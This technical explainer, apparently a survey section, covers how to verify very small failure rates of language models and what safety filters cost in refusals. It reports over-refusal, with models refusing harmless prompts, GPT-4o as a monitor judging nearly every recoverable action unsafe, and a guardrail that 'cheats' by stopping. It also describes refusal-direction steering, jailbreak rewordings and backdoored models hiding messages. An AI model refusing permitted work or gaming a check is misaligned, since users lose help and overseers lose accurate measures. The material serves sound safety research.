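The judge causes a worse problem, because choosing the highest-scoring replies also selects the judge's mistakes. Suppose it gives a score of 100 to 1% of harmless replies. About nine tenths of the replies with that score would then be harmless, and the measured CVaR at 1% would be 100. Training on this tail would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless replies. A severe reply that the judge scores 0 would never enter the tail. The opponent's rule limits the error, but not by much. If the judge's scores are off by 0.05 on average, the CVaR at 1% can be off by as much as 5.

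Reward models learn mostly from typical replies, so their scores are probably least reliable at the extremes. Zhao and colleagues read samples by hand before setting their thresholds because nonsense and irrelevant text also got low rewards, though usually not below the cutoff. When Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge on a new set of attack prompts, the CVaR weighting's advantage over the mean limit shrank to 28.6% wins against 24.9% losses, with the rest ties. Both the prompts and the judge had changed, so the cost model may not be the only reason the advantage shrank.

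*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* suggests having people score a set of replies to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. This would remove the reward model from the evaluation, but at α = 1% people would have to score at least a hundred replies per prompt to get one in the tail.

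## How small a failure probability can be verified?

Plain sampling can verify a failure probability of about 3/n after n replies without a failure. Testers with access to the model's weights can use importance sampling to verify probabilities at least ten times smaller. In practice, the judge's mistakes often keep the smallest verifiable probability well above one in a million. Every method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones.

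### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n independent replies and none is harmful. If the true probability of harm were p, the chance of seeing no harmful replies would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−n·p). This falls to 5% when n·p is about 3, so the tester can be 95% confident that p is at most 3/n. The tester needs 300 replies, all harmless, to support a limit of 1 in 100, and 3 million to support a limit of 1 in a million. If one reply is harmful, the upper limit rises to 4.7/n, and the tester needs 4.7 million replies to support the 1 in a million limit.

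The test is conservative. A model that fails once in 2 million draws meets a limit of one in a million, but has only a 22% chance of producing the 3 million clean replies needed to pass. To pass 95% of the time, a model must fail no more than about once in 58 million draws.

A large provider could easily generate 3 million replies, but judging them accurately is much harder. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so 3 million replies is less than two minutes of traffic.

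The number of replies needed also depends on what the guarantee covers. If a tester samples 3,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and none of the 3 million replies is harmful, the test supports a limit of one in a million on the average probability of harm across those prompts. For each individual prompt, it supports a limit of only 1 in 1,000. A limit of one in a million for every prompt would take at least 3 billion replies.

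### Drawing from a less safe model

Importance sampling draws replies from a second model that fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. If P is the original model, Q the second model, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then

P(harm | x) = Σ Q(y | x) · [P(y | x)/Q(y | x)] · h(y)

The tester estimates this sum by drawing replies from Q, scoring each harmful reply as P/Q and each harmless one as zero, and averaging the scores. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every harmful reply that P can.

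Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 draws, and the second model gives each of those harmful replies 2,000 times as often, so 20% of its replies are harmful. About 100 of 500 draws from the second model are then harmful, and each is given a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a typical error of 9%. Sampling directly from the original model would take 1.25 million draws to reach the same precision.

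Real savings are much smaller because no known method raises the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor. The ratio P/Q is the product of the ratios for each token, so a 1% discrepancy per token in the same direction grows to a factor of 145 over 500 tokens. A few replies with very large ratios can then dominate the estimate.

Angell and colleagues make the second model by steering the first. They compare its hidden activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove that direction while the model writes. To keep the two models close, they can mix the original token probabilities back in or return to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose these settings using 10% of the requests.

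This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws. If a harmful reply has that probability, 500 plain draws would contain none 95% of the time. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

Some of their estimates are far smaller. In the rewording test described earlier, they put Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply at 5 in a trillion for one request and 0.15% for the most dangerous rewording of that request. Plain sampling supports the higher estimates. When they drew 100 replies per request from Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests produced a harmful reply, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings.

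The smallest estimates have no such support, because the reference values came from 10,000 plain draws, too few to distinguish a probability of one in a million from five in a trillion. Even if ten of the 10,000 replies were harmful, the 95% range for the true probability would be about 0.05% to 0.18%.

An estimate can also be far too low if steering misses one way of doing harm. Suppose a model does harm once in 10,000 draws, and 99% of those harmful replies are in a cipher that steering doesn't make more common. A sample of 500 will probably contain none of the cipher replies. The estimate will then be around one in a million, a hundred times too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

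### How well the estimates hold up

Liu and colleagues reran Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, using jailbreak prompts and 1,024 draws. They compared it with their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, which uses the original model to generate many replies in parallel. At intervals, the method groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to become harmful. It copies some replies in the groups that seem more likely to become harmful, drops some in crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same.

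| Type of request | 10,000 plain draws | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The comparison is probably unfair to importance sampling. In the first two rows, only 2.3% and 1.9% of the steered model's replies were harmful, which is lower than the original model's rate, so the steering seems to have been badly tuned. But someone testing a new model could make the same mistake and would have no reference column to check against.

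The weighted ensemble's own gains were modest. Its best settings were about twice as efficient as plain sampling for an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

Weighted ensembles have an advantage over importance sampling when the definition of harm changes. In another test on the story model, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, the importance sampling estimate was 58% too low, because the second model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The best weighted ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the true value.

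*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest probabilities that anyone has checked. Its method retrains a copy of the model, rather than steering the model, to make the rare event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original. Plain sampling needs about 100 billion draws to estimate a probability of one in a billion to within 10%. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

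Those events were appearances of a particular token in up to 50 tokens of text, generated by models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues chose them because the network outputs the token's probability at every step, so an ordinary reply helps measure the true rate even if the token never appears. This shortcut isn't available for harm that a judge has to recognise. The estimates were also rough. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller model, 95% of estimates from 128 draws fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

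### Rare prompts

Earlier work looked for rare prompts instead of rare draws. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random strings of tokens to deterministic models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a given token would be the most likely next one, for tokens with true rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They established those rates with 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

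Importance sampling over the inputs was the most accurate method. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations and calculates how much of the distribution's tail would produce the token. It was less accurate, but it doesn't need an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

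For the rarest tokens, searches over inputs often find nothing and return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best method depends on which kind of error matters more. Their new method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tended to overestimate, and could score better when underestimates counted much more heavily. Underestimates should count much more heavily for a safety guarantee, since they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

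Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from tested prompts to a larger number of untested ones. They measure each prompt's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = a·ψₙ + b

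Here ψₙ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose that p is 1 in 10,000 for the top 1 in 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 for the top 1 in 1,000. Along the line, each tenfold increase in n then multiplies log p by 0.75. The predicted worst probability is 0.56% among 10,000 prompts, 2.1% among 100,000 and 5.4% among a million.

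Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues use their estimates of harm instead, but they forecast from the observed distribution without fitting a curve to its tail, so they can't predict prompts worse than any in the test.

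### Two guarantees from limited data

Some methods guarantee a limit without measuring the rate precisely. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety test to training under an average-cost limit:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model on the first set, under a stricter limit than the real one so that it is likely to pass.
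3. Score its replies to the second set, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost, mean + t·s/√m. Here m is the number of replies, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t depends on the confidence level.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and let the developer decide whether to keep the old model.

At 90% confidence, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. This 10% is the test's error rate, and a model that passes may still give some very harmful replies.

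The guarantee assumes that the samples are independent, the sample mean is normally distributed, and users' prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. Normality is a poor assumption when severe harm is rare. In the 0/1/100 example, a test of 1,000 replies may well contain no severe reply, and the 95% bound would then be around 0.015, below the true mean of 0.11.

Chittepu and colleagues also describe a bound that needs only a known maximum score. If the maximum is 100, the bound adds 3.9 to the mean score measured on 1,000 replies, at 95% confidence. Reducing this margin to 0.1 takes 1.5 million replies.

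The guarantee also depends on the learned cost model being correct. That model is trained only on comparisons of which of two replies is more harmful, so adding the same amount to every cost would fit the training data equally well. A cost limit of zero therefore has no fixed meaning until someone checks what costs the model assigns to harmless replies.

In 30 trials at 90% confidence, the procedure never returned a model that exceeded the limit. The 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is therefore 9.5%, just below the promised 10%. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials include no case of the procedure rejecting a bad model. In a single run at each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF, which has no final test, missed the two strictest.

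*Conformal Policy Control* limits how far a new model may depart from a trusted one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) cap each reply's probability at β times its probability under the trusted model, and then rescale:

P_β(y | x) ∝ min(P_new(y | x), β·P_trusted(y | x))

A small β gives the trusted model and a large one gives the new model. The table shows an example with three possible replies.

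| Reply | Trusted model | New model | New model with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Full answer | 9% | 40% | 45% |
| Harmful answer | 1% | 30% | 5% |

A developer who accepts 5% harmful answers can set β to 3 here and give full answers five times as often as the trusted model does. In practice, the developer doesn't know the true rates of harm but has scored replies from the trusted model. Reweighting those replies, as in importance sampling, gives an estimate for each β. The developer raises β and stops before the estimate exceeds the budget d. As a precaution, each estimate includes one imaginary reply with the maximum score B. The resulting guarantee is

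E[C] ≤ d + max(d, B − d)·ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one scored reply were different.

The theorem assumes that the trusted model meets the budget, scores have a known maximum, and prompts keep coming from the same population. It also requires exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues approximate because they take too long to compute exactly. The guarantee holds on average over prompts, so results can be much worse for one kind of prompt.

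The imaginary reply limits how small a budget the method can enforce. Even when n equally weighted replies all score zero, the imaginary reply adds B/(n + 1) to the estimate, so a budget of one in a million with B = 1 needs about a million scored replies. The published tests used much looser limits. One test kept rule violations near 20% while choosing training data for a prediction model. Another had a small language model design artificial protein-like sequences. Without control, more than 80% of the model's proposals broke the rules. Moderate limits slightly improved the best designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a test on medical questions, a related method by the same group removed doubtful claims from finished answers and kept the share of false claims at or below the target.

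### The floor set by the judge

For very rare failures, the judge's false alarms matter much more than its misses. Suppose one reply in a million is harmful, and the judge catches 99% of harmful replies but flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.1%, a thousand times the true rate. To correct this by subtraction, the tester would have to know the false-alarm rate to within one in a million. People would have to label about a billion harmless replies to measure it that precisely.

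Importance sampling has the same problem, because it estimates how often the original model writes something the judge flags, including false alarms. If the steered model is as likely as the original model to write a given harmless reply, one false alarm on that reply among 500 draws adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate.

A practical remedy is to have people check every flagged reply, which removes the false alarms if the reviewers make no mistakes. In a test of 3 million replies, a judge that flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones would leave about 3,000 to check.

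Training can turn a judge's small miss rate into a large measurement error. If the judge misses 1% of harmful replies at random, a true rate of one in a million is measured as 0.99 in a million, which is a small error. But suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 draws, and training removes every kind of harmful reply that the judge catches. The 1% that it misses remain, so the true rate is 1 in 100,000 while the measured rate is zero. More draws will not correct this unless someone changes the judge.

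To find missed harm, people also have to read replies that the judge passed. By the rule of three again, reading 3,000 of these without finding any harm shows with 95% confidence that the rate of missed harm among them is at most about 1 in 1,000. A claimed failure rate of one in a million therefore relies on the judge being more accurate than anyone has verified. The exceptions are harms that a program can recognise exactly, such as a payment above a limit.

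### When users' prompts differ from the test

Suppose a test of 3 million replies contains no failures, but a new kind of prompt later grows to 1 in 10,000 requests. If a tenth of the replies to it are harmful, the overall failure rate rises by 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the limit of 1 in a million. The test was correct for the old prompts, but it didn't include any of the new ones.

A developer can allow for limited changes in the mix of prompts. If no prompt's share of traffic grows by more than a factor of k, the overall failure rate grows by at most a factor of k. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million when shares can grow up to tenfold therefore needs a measured limit of one in 10 million, which requires 30 million clean replies. CVaR limits its opponent by the same rule, applied to replies instead of prompts. The guarantee does not cover a prompt whose share in the test was zero.

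Jones and colleagues tested only changes in the number of prompts, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest using their forecasts for monitoring after release and updating them regularly with new traffic. Prinster and colleagues say that a developer may have to recalibrate when the prompts change. Monitoring can shorten the time a guarantee is wrong, but some harm may occur before anyone notices the change.

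### Using a limit that nobody can measure

A developer can sometimes support a very small limit on the probability of failure by testing the model and its filter separately. Suppose the model produces a harmful reply in at most one of every 10,000 draws, and the filter misses at most 1% of those harmful replies. The probability that a harmful reply reaches the user is then at most one in a million. By the rule of three, supporting the first limit requires 30,000 replies from the model with none harmful, and supporting the second requires 300 harmful replies from the model, all caught by the filter. Together, these results give at least 90% confidence that both limits hold.

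The 300 harmful replies have to resemble those the model would write by chance. Collecting them by plain sampling would take about 3 million draws, so the developer would probably use a steered model. The result would then again depend on whether steering produces all the important kinds of harm. If the filter misses half of the replies to a new jailbreak, the 1% figure no longer applies.

An inaccurate estimate can still help to choose between designs. If a method always overestimates by a factor of ten, it will still rank two models correctly. Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower its own estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training against them, as developers already do. With activation extrapolation, training could also lower the probability of failures that no search has found. However, training would also exploit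 any error in the estimate, so the estimate might fall without failures becoming less likely.

A failure limit too low to measure is a poor rule for deciding whether to release a model. A test of 3 million replies would nearly always find no failures, whether the model fails once in a billion replies or once in a trillion. A developer can use one in a billion as a design target, but should publish the limit that the tests support and state separately which further reductions depend on assumptions about the filter, the judge or the users.

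## What does each criterion cost in refusals and lost help?

Any safeguard that has to recognise harm will miss some of it and block some harmless requests. As the permitted rate of misses falls, the share of harmless requests blocked rises, and a guarantee of no misses usually means blocking everything. The share blocked at a given limit on misses depends mostly on how well the system distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Models differ so much in this ability that those that refuse most are not reliably the safest.

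### A worked detector

Suppose a detector scores each request, and the system refuses every request that scores above a cutoff. Scores for harmless requests are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful requests have the same distribution centred on 4. To miss only 1% of harmful requests, the system needs a cutoff of 1.67, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean score for harmful requests. It then refuses 4.7% of harmless requests.

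| Harmful requests missed | Cutoff | Harmless requests blocked | Lost answers that one miss must outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.67 | 4.7% | 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 18% | 78,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.28 | 39% | 970,000 |
| None | below every score | 100% | no finite number |

The last column assumes that one request in 1,000 is harmful. At a cutoff t, the harmful curve is exp(4t − 8) times as high as the harmless one, so lowering the cutoff slightly blocks 999/exp(4t − 8) more harmless requests for each extra harmful one. A developer who limits misses to 0.1% of harmful requests is acting as if one harmful reply were as bad as 78,000 lost answers. That weighting could be right when the harmful reply helps with a pathogen, but it is too high when the reply is only rude.

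Improving the detector prevents far more refusals of harmless requests than slightly loosening the limit does. If the two curves were five standard deviations apart instead of four, a detector held to a 0.1% miss rate would block 2.8% of harmless requests instead of 18%.

Disguised requests, by contrast, lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Suppose that 0.5% of harmful requests are so well disguised that the detector scores them just like harmless ones. To miss only 0.1% of all harmful requests, the system has to catch four fifths of the disguised ones, and the cutoff that does so also blocks four fifths of the harmless requests.

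### The same detector under the four criteria

The criteria differ most in refusals and lost help when some harms are much worse than others. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1% of them about biology, and one request in 1,000 is harmful, both in biology and elsewhere. A harmful reply has a harm score of 1,000 in biology and 1 elsewhere, and the model answers every harmful request that the detector misses. The developer can use one detector cutoff for all requests, or a strict cutoff for biology and a looser one for the rest.

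| | One cutoff | Strict for biology, looser elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed, biology | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Harmful requests missed, elsewhere | 0.1% | 1% |
| All harmless requests blocked | 18% | 5.1% |
| Harmless biology requests blocked | 18% | 39% |
| Total expected harm | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Expected number of harmful replies | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Average of the worst one in 10 million, CVaR | 101 | 11 |
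| Maximum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under a limit on average harm, the two designs are equally safe, but the one with two cutoffs blocks less than a third as many harmless requests. A chance constraint that allows two harmful replies per million rules out the two-cutoff design, which produces about ten. If the constraint covered only severe replies, the developer could meet it with no filter outside biology. Under CVaR with a very small α, the strict biology cutoff does better. Both designs fail a worst-case limit below 1,000, and with this detector only a system that blocks every biology request would pass.

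The design that refuses fewer harmless requests overall does not refuse fewer for every user. Its overall rate is 5.1%, but it refuses 39% of a biology student's harmless requests so that it can refuse fewer from other users.

### Filtering tokens by how the reply is likely to end

A system can also intervene while the model is writing. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) gives each partial reply a value V, the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the original model continues from there. At every step, the method drops the tokens that would bring V below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the others. If V is exact and at least one token always passes, the finished reply is safe with probability at least c, which amounts to a chance constraint with δ = 1 − c.

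An intervention is needless if the original reply would have ended safely but V fell below c along the way. Einbinder and colleagues prove that

share of safe replies disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

where p is the probability that the original model answers the prompt safely. If p is 0.99 for every prompt, the bound is 1% at c = 0.5, 9% at c = 0.9 and 100% at c = 0.99.

The proof uses the odds of a harmful ending, (1 − V)/V, which start at 1 to 99 when p = 0.99. Among replies that end safely, the expected odds after the next token equal the present odds. By Ville's inequality, a quantity with this property that is never negative has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. For V to fall to 0.9, the odds must rise to 1 to 9, which is 11 times their starting value, so this happens in at most one safe reply in 11.

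When p and c are both close to 1, the bound is roughly the model's own failure rate divided by the permitted failure rate. To promise at most 1% needless interventions, a developer therefore needs a model about a hundred times safer than the guarantee requires. If the guarantee allows one harmful reply in 1,000, the model alone should produce only about one in 100,000.

The actual rate of needless interventions can be much lower than the bound. If a single token determines whether a reply will be harmful, V jumps to 0 or 1 and no safe reply falls below the threshold. Needless interventions come from safe replies that look dangerous for a while, such as one that describes a scam before explaining how to avoid it.

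In practice nobody knows V, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to predict it from the model's hidden state. They then choose c using a separate set of safe replies, so that the filter disturbs at most a chosen share of them. This calibration guarantees that limit, but the guarantee of safe endings still requires the true V. The software also draws only a limited number of candidate tokens at each step. If all of them fail, it takes the one with the highest predicted value, a weakness it shares with InferenceGuard.

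They tested the filter with three open models on three sets of safety prompts. The table gives results from one comparison, with controlled decoding, which makes safer tokens more likely without excluding any.

| Prompt set | Harmless replies, model alone | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Safe replies the filter may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
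| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The values in the last column are high. The filter cut harmful replies on HH-RLHF from 16% to 6.5%, but to do so it was allowed to change almost half of the safe ones. A changed reply isn't necessarily worse. Across a range of settings, the filter stayed closer to the original model's text than competing methods did, without a significant loss of helpfulness on replies that were already safe. Controlled decoding ran at its mildest setting in this comparison, so the gap in harmlessness probably overstates the filter's advantage. Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the training replies and judged the results.

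Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, smooth the risk signal over the whole reply so that one alarming token doesn't trigger a needless refusal. They report that their method defends against jailbreaks better than eight others and gives good answers to neutral prompts. But smoothing also delays detection when a single token does make a reply dangerous.

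### Answering only where several models agree

Some harms defeat every judge, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore use agreement between models instead of a harm score. The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The procedure is as follows:

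1. Pick a model at random and draw a reply from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that reply.
3. Accept the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

With three models, two of them assumed safe, the system accepts a reply with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest model probabilities divided by the average of all three. If the models give a reply probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1%, those averages are 1.5% and 2%, so the system accepts it 75% of the time. If a hostile model gives a planted reply a probability of 90% and the other two each give it 0.01%, the system accepts it about once in 3,000 times.

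For every prompt and every definition of harm, the probability of a harmful reply is at most R times the average for the s safest of the k models. A lower s makes the output safer, but with s = 1 a single hostile model can force the system to abstain by assigning zero probability to everything the other models generate. With s = k the system accepts every draw, so it offers no protection against a hostile model.

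The system abstains less often when the limit on rounds, R, is higher. If each round has probability Z of producing an accepted reply, the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. With Z = 0.1, it abstains 90% of the time when R = 1, 35% when R = 10 and 1% when R = 44. But a limit of 44 rounds also allows 44 times the risk of the safe models, which is tolerable only if that risk is tiny.

The overlap between safe models, Z, becomes tiny for long text. Suppose that at each step two safe models assign the same probabilities to a set of tokens totaling 90%, and each spreads its remaining 10% over tokens the other would never pick. After 100 tokens, their overlap is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and a system that relied on this overlap would abstain almost every time. Kalai and colleagues call small overlap a crucial limitation, and expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified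 outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

Their image experiment avoided this problem. It used three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the system never returned a picture with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same image model, so they agreed perfectly. The theory gives Z = 0.5 for this set-up, so the expected abstention rates are 50% with one round and 6% with four, which fits the results given the small sample. The system would abstain more often if the safe sources were separately trained models.

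Consensus also offers little protection against a jailbreak that works on most of the models, since most of them would then produce the harmful reply. Kalai and colleagues recommend the method more for backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) describes a variant that never abstains. After R rejections, it takes the rejected replies with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the probabilities given by the models that rate it most likely, and it returns the reply with the largest sum. This adds a term to the risk bound, (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ, where ρ is the chance that a reply chosen this way is harmful. The added risk comes from exactly the cases in which the original method would have abstained.

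*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports that a variant of the original method raised the "safe rate" from 20.4% to 82.9% and cut abstention from 71.8% to zero. The safe rate is the share of cases that end in a reply from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. The remaining cases, which ended in replies from unsafe models, rose from 7.8% to 17.1%. When the simulated unsafe models colluded, that share rose from 15.6% to 32.1%. The variant answers far more often, and a larger fraction of its answers come from safe models, but a developer who cares about the total number of dangerous replies would prefer the original method.

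### When stopping does harm

Kalai and colleagues treat an abstention as safe, which is reasonable for most chat requests but not for an agent partway through a task.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter for language models that take actions. In their main test, a model steers a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. The filter is a fine-tuned model with a billion parameters. It monitors whether an action will make a crash unavoidable, and it has a fallback policy that can steer the car itself. When the fallback policy did all the steering, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed, by crashing or leaving the road, in 18.8%. With a controller that had perfect knowledge of the scene, the car reached its goal in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%.

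Pandya and colleagues then used guardrails to supervise other models' driving. A version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, that was retrained for this task had the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than that of the unsupervised models. It could only intervene by stopping, which ended the simulation before the car hit anything. They say this lets it "cheat", because a real car at speed keeps moving after its software refuses to steer.

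A cautious monitor doesn't help without a good fallback. GPT-4o, prompted but not trained to act as the guardrail, judged nearly every recoverable action unsafe, and its own steering still failed in 68.2% of runs. The trained guardrail rejected only 1% of recoverable actions, but it approved 44% of the actions from which its own recovery policy then failed.

Refusing to act can do harm even when an agent controls nothing physical. In a shopping test, an agent had a few steps to bring a basket under a $50 budget before checkout, so refusing to act would leave the user over budget. The guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, as did GPT-4o without additional training.

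If such refusals got a positive harm score, a system could no longer meet all four criteria by doing nothing. But to score them, someone has to work out what would have happened after the refusal, and a judge who reads only the text cannot know that.

### How often models refuse needlessly

Measuring over-refusal takes a separate test. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a harm classifier will label a needless refusal "safe" because the refusal contains nothing harmful. The paper therefore counts refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". This search misses answers that silently omit the important part, so *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-level scale, from a direct answer through partial refusal to a shutdown that blocks even safe related requests.

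The best-known tests are XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on these and two other sets. The table shows OR-Bench results for four of the models. Its last column gives how far apart the two curves in the worked detector example would have to be to produce each pair of rates.

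| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully | Equivalent separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |

The translation is rough, because a model can also give a harmful prompt a harmless answer. But it explains why Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two error rates across models. Some models separate harmful requests from harmless ones better than others do. Qwen-2.5-7B does better than Llama-3-8B on both error rates, and Airavata-7B does badly on both. If the models differed only in their cutoff, those that refused more would give fewer harmful answers. A developer who changes only the cutoff still faces that trade-off. Under this translation, DeepSeek-R1-7B would have to refuse about 28%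 of harmless prompts to get its harmful answers down to Llama's 0.30%.

The refusals also affect some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate on the same test. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Disabled people, by contrast, had weaker protection against abusive prompts.

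All of these figures come from greedy decoding, so they show which prompts a model refuses, not how often it would refuse them when sampling. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates the probability of refusal for a single prompt by adding up the probabilities of a list of standard refusals, which underestimates it if the model also refuses in other words. This probability matters because users can retry. If a harmless request has a 20% chance of refusal on each independent draw, two attempts will both fail only 4% of the time, but retrying doesn't help if the model always refuses the request.

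*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the older tests close to saturated on six current models, so these tests no longer distinguish the best models. Newer kinds of input are harder. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of spoken requests that only seem harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background lowered every model's average refusal rate, so the models were refusing partly because they made too little use of what they could hear.

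### Caution outside the model

A model that rarely refuses can still be part of a cautious service. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 itself, but added separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic said it tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. When they triggered, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over, so the user didn't get a refusal.

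The 5% includes correct interventions, but probably not many. If one session in 1,000 were malicious and the classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions, at least 98% of the interventions would be mistakes. Each mistake loses less help if the system hands over to a weaker model instead of refusing. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much, mistaken handovers in 5% of sessions would lose 1% of the help, compared with 5% for refusals. The average loss would again be too low for biologists, who may get the weaker model most of the time.

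thezvi argues that the realistic alternative to losing Fable 5 in 5% of cases was to use the weaker model in all of them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* makes the same case: a very broad classifier allowed an earlier release, and waiting for a precise one would have delayed the benefits. That is a good argument for starting out conservative, provided the developer then narrows the filter.

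Anthropic has since tightened some safeguards and loosened others. After a jailbreak led to US export controls, Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Montti warned that the classifier might also catch harmless requests (2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). In August, Anthropic cut biology handovers by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

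An 85% cut in interventions could come from a better classifier or from a looser cutoff. To reduce the share of harmless requests blocked from 18% to 2.8%, the worked detector must either separate harmful from harmless requests by five standard deviations instead of four, or miss 18 times as many harmful requests. Readers can tell which happened only if the figure for misses is published alongside the figure for interventions.

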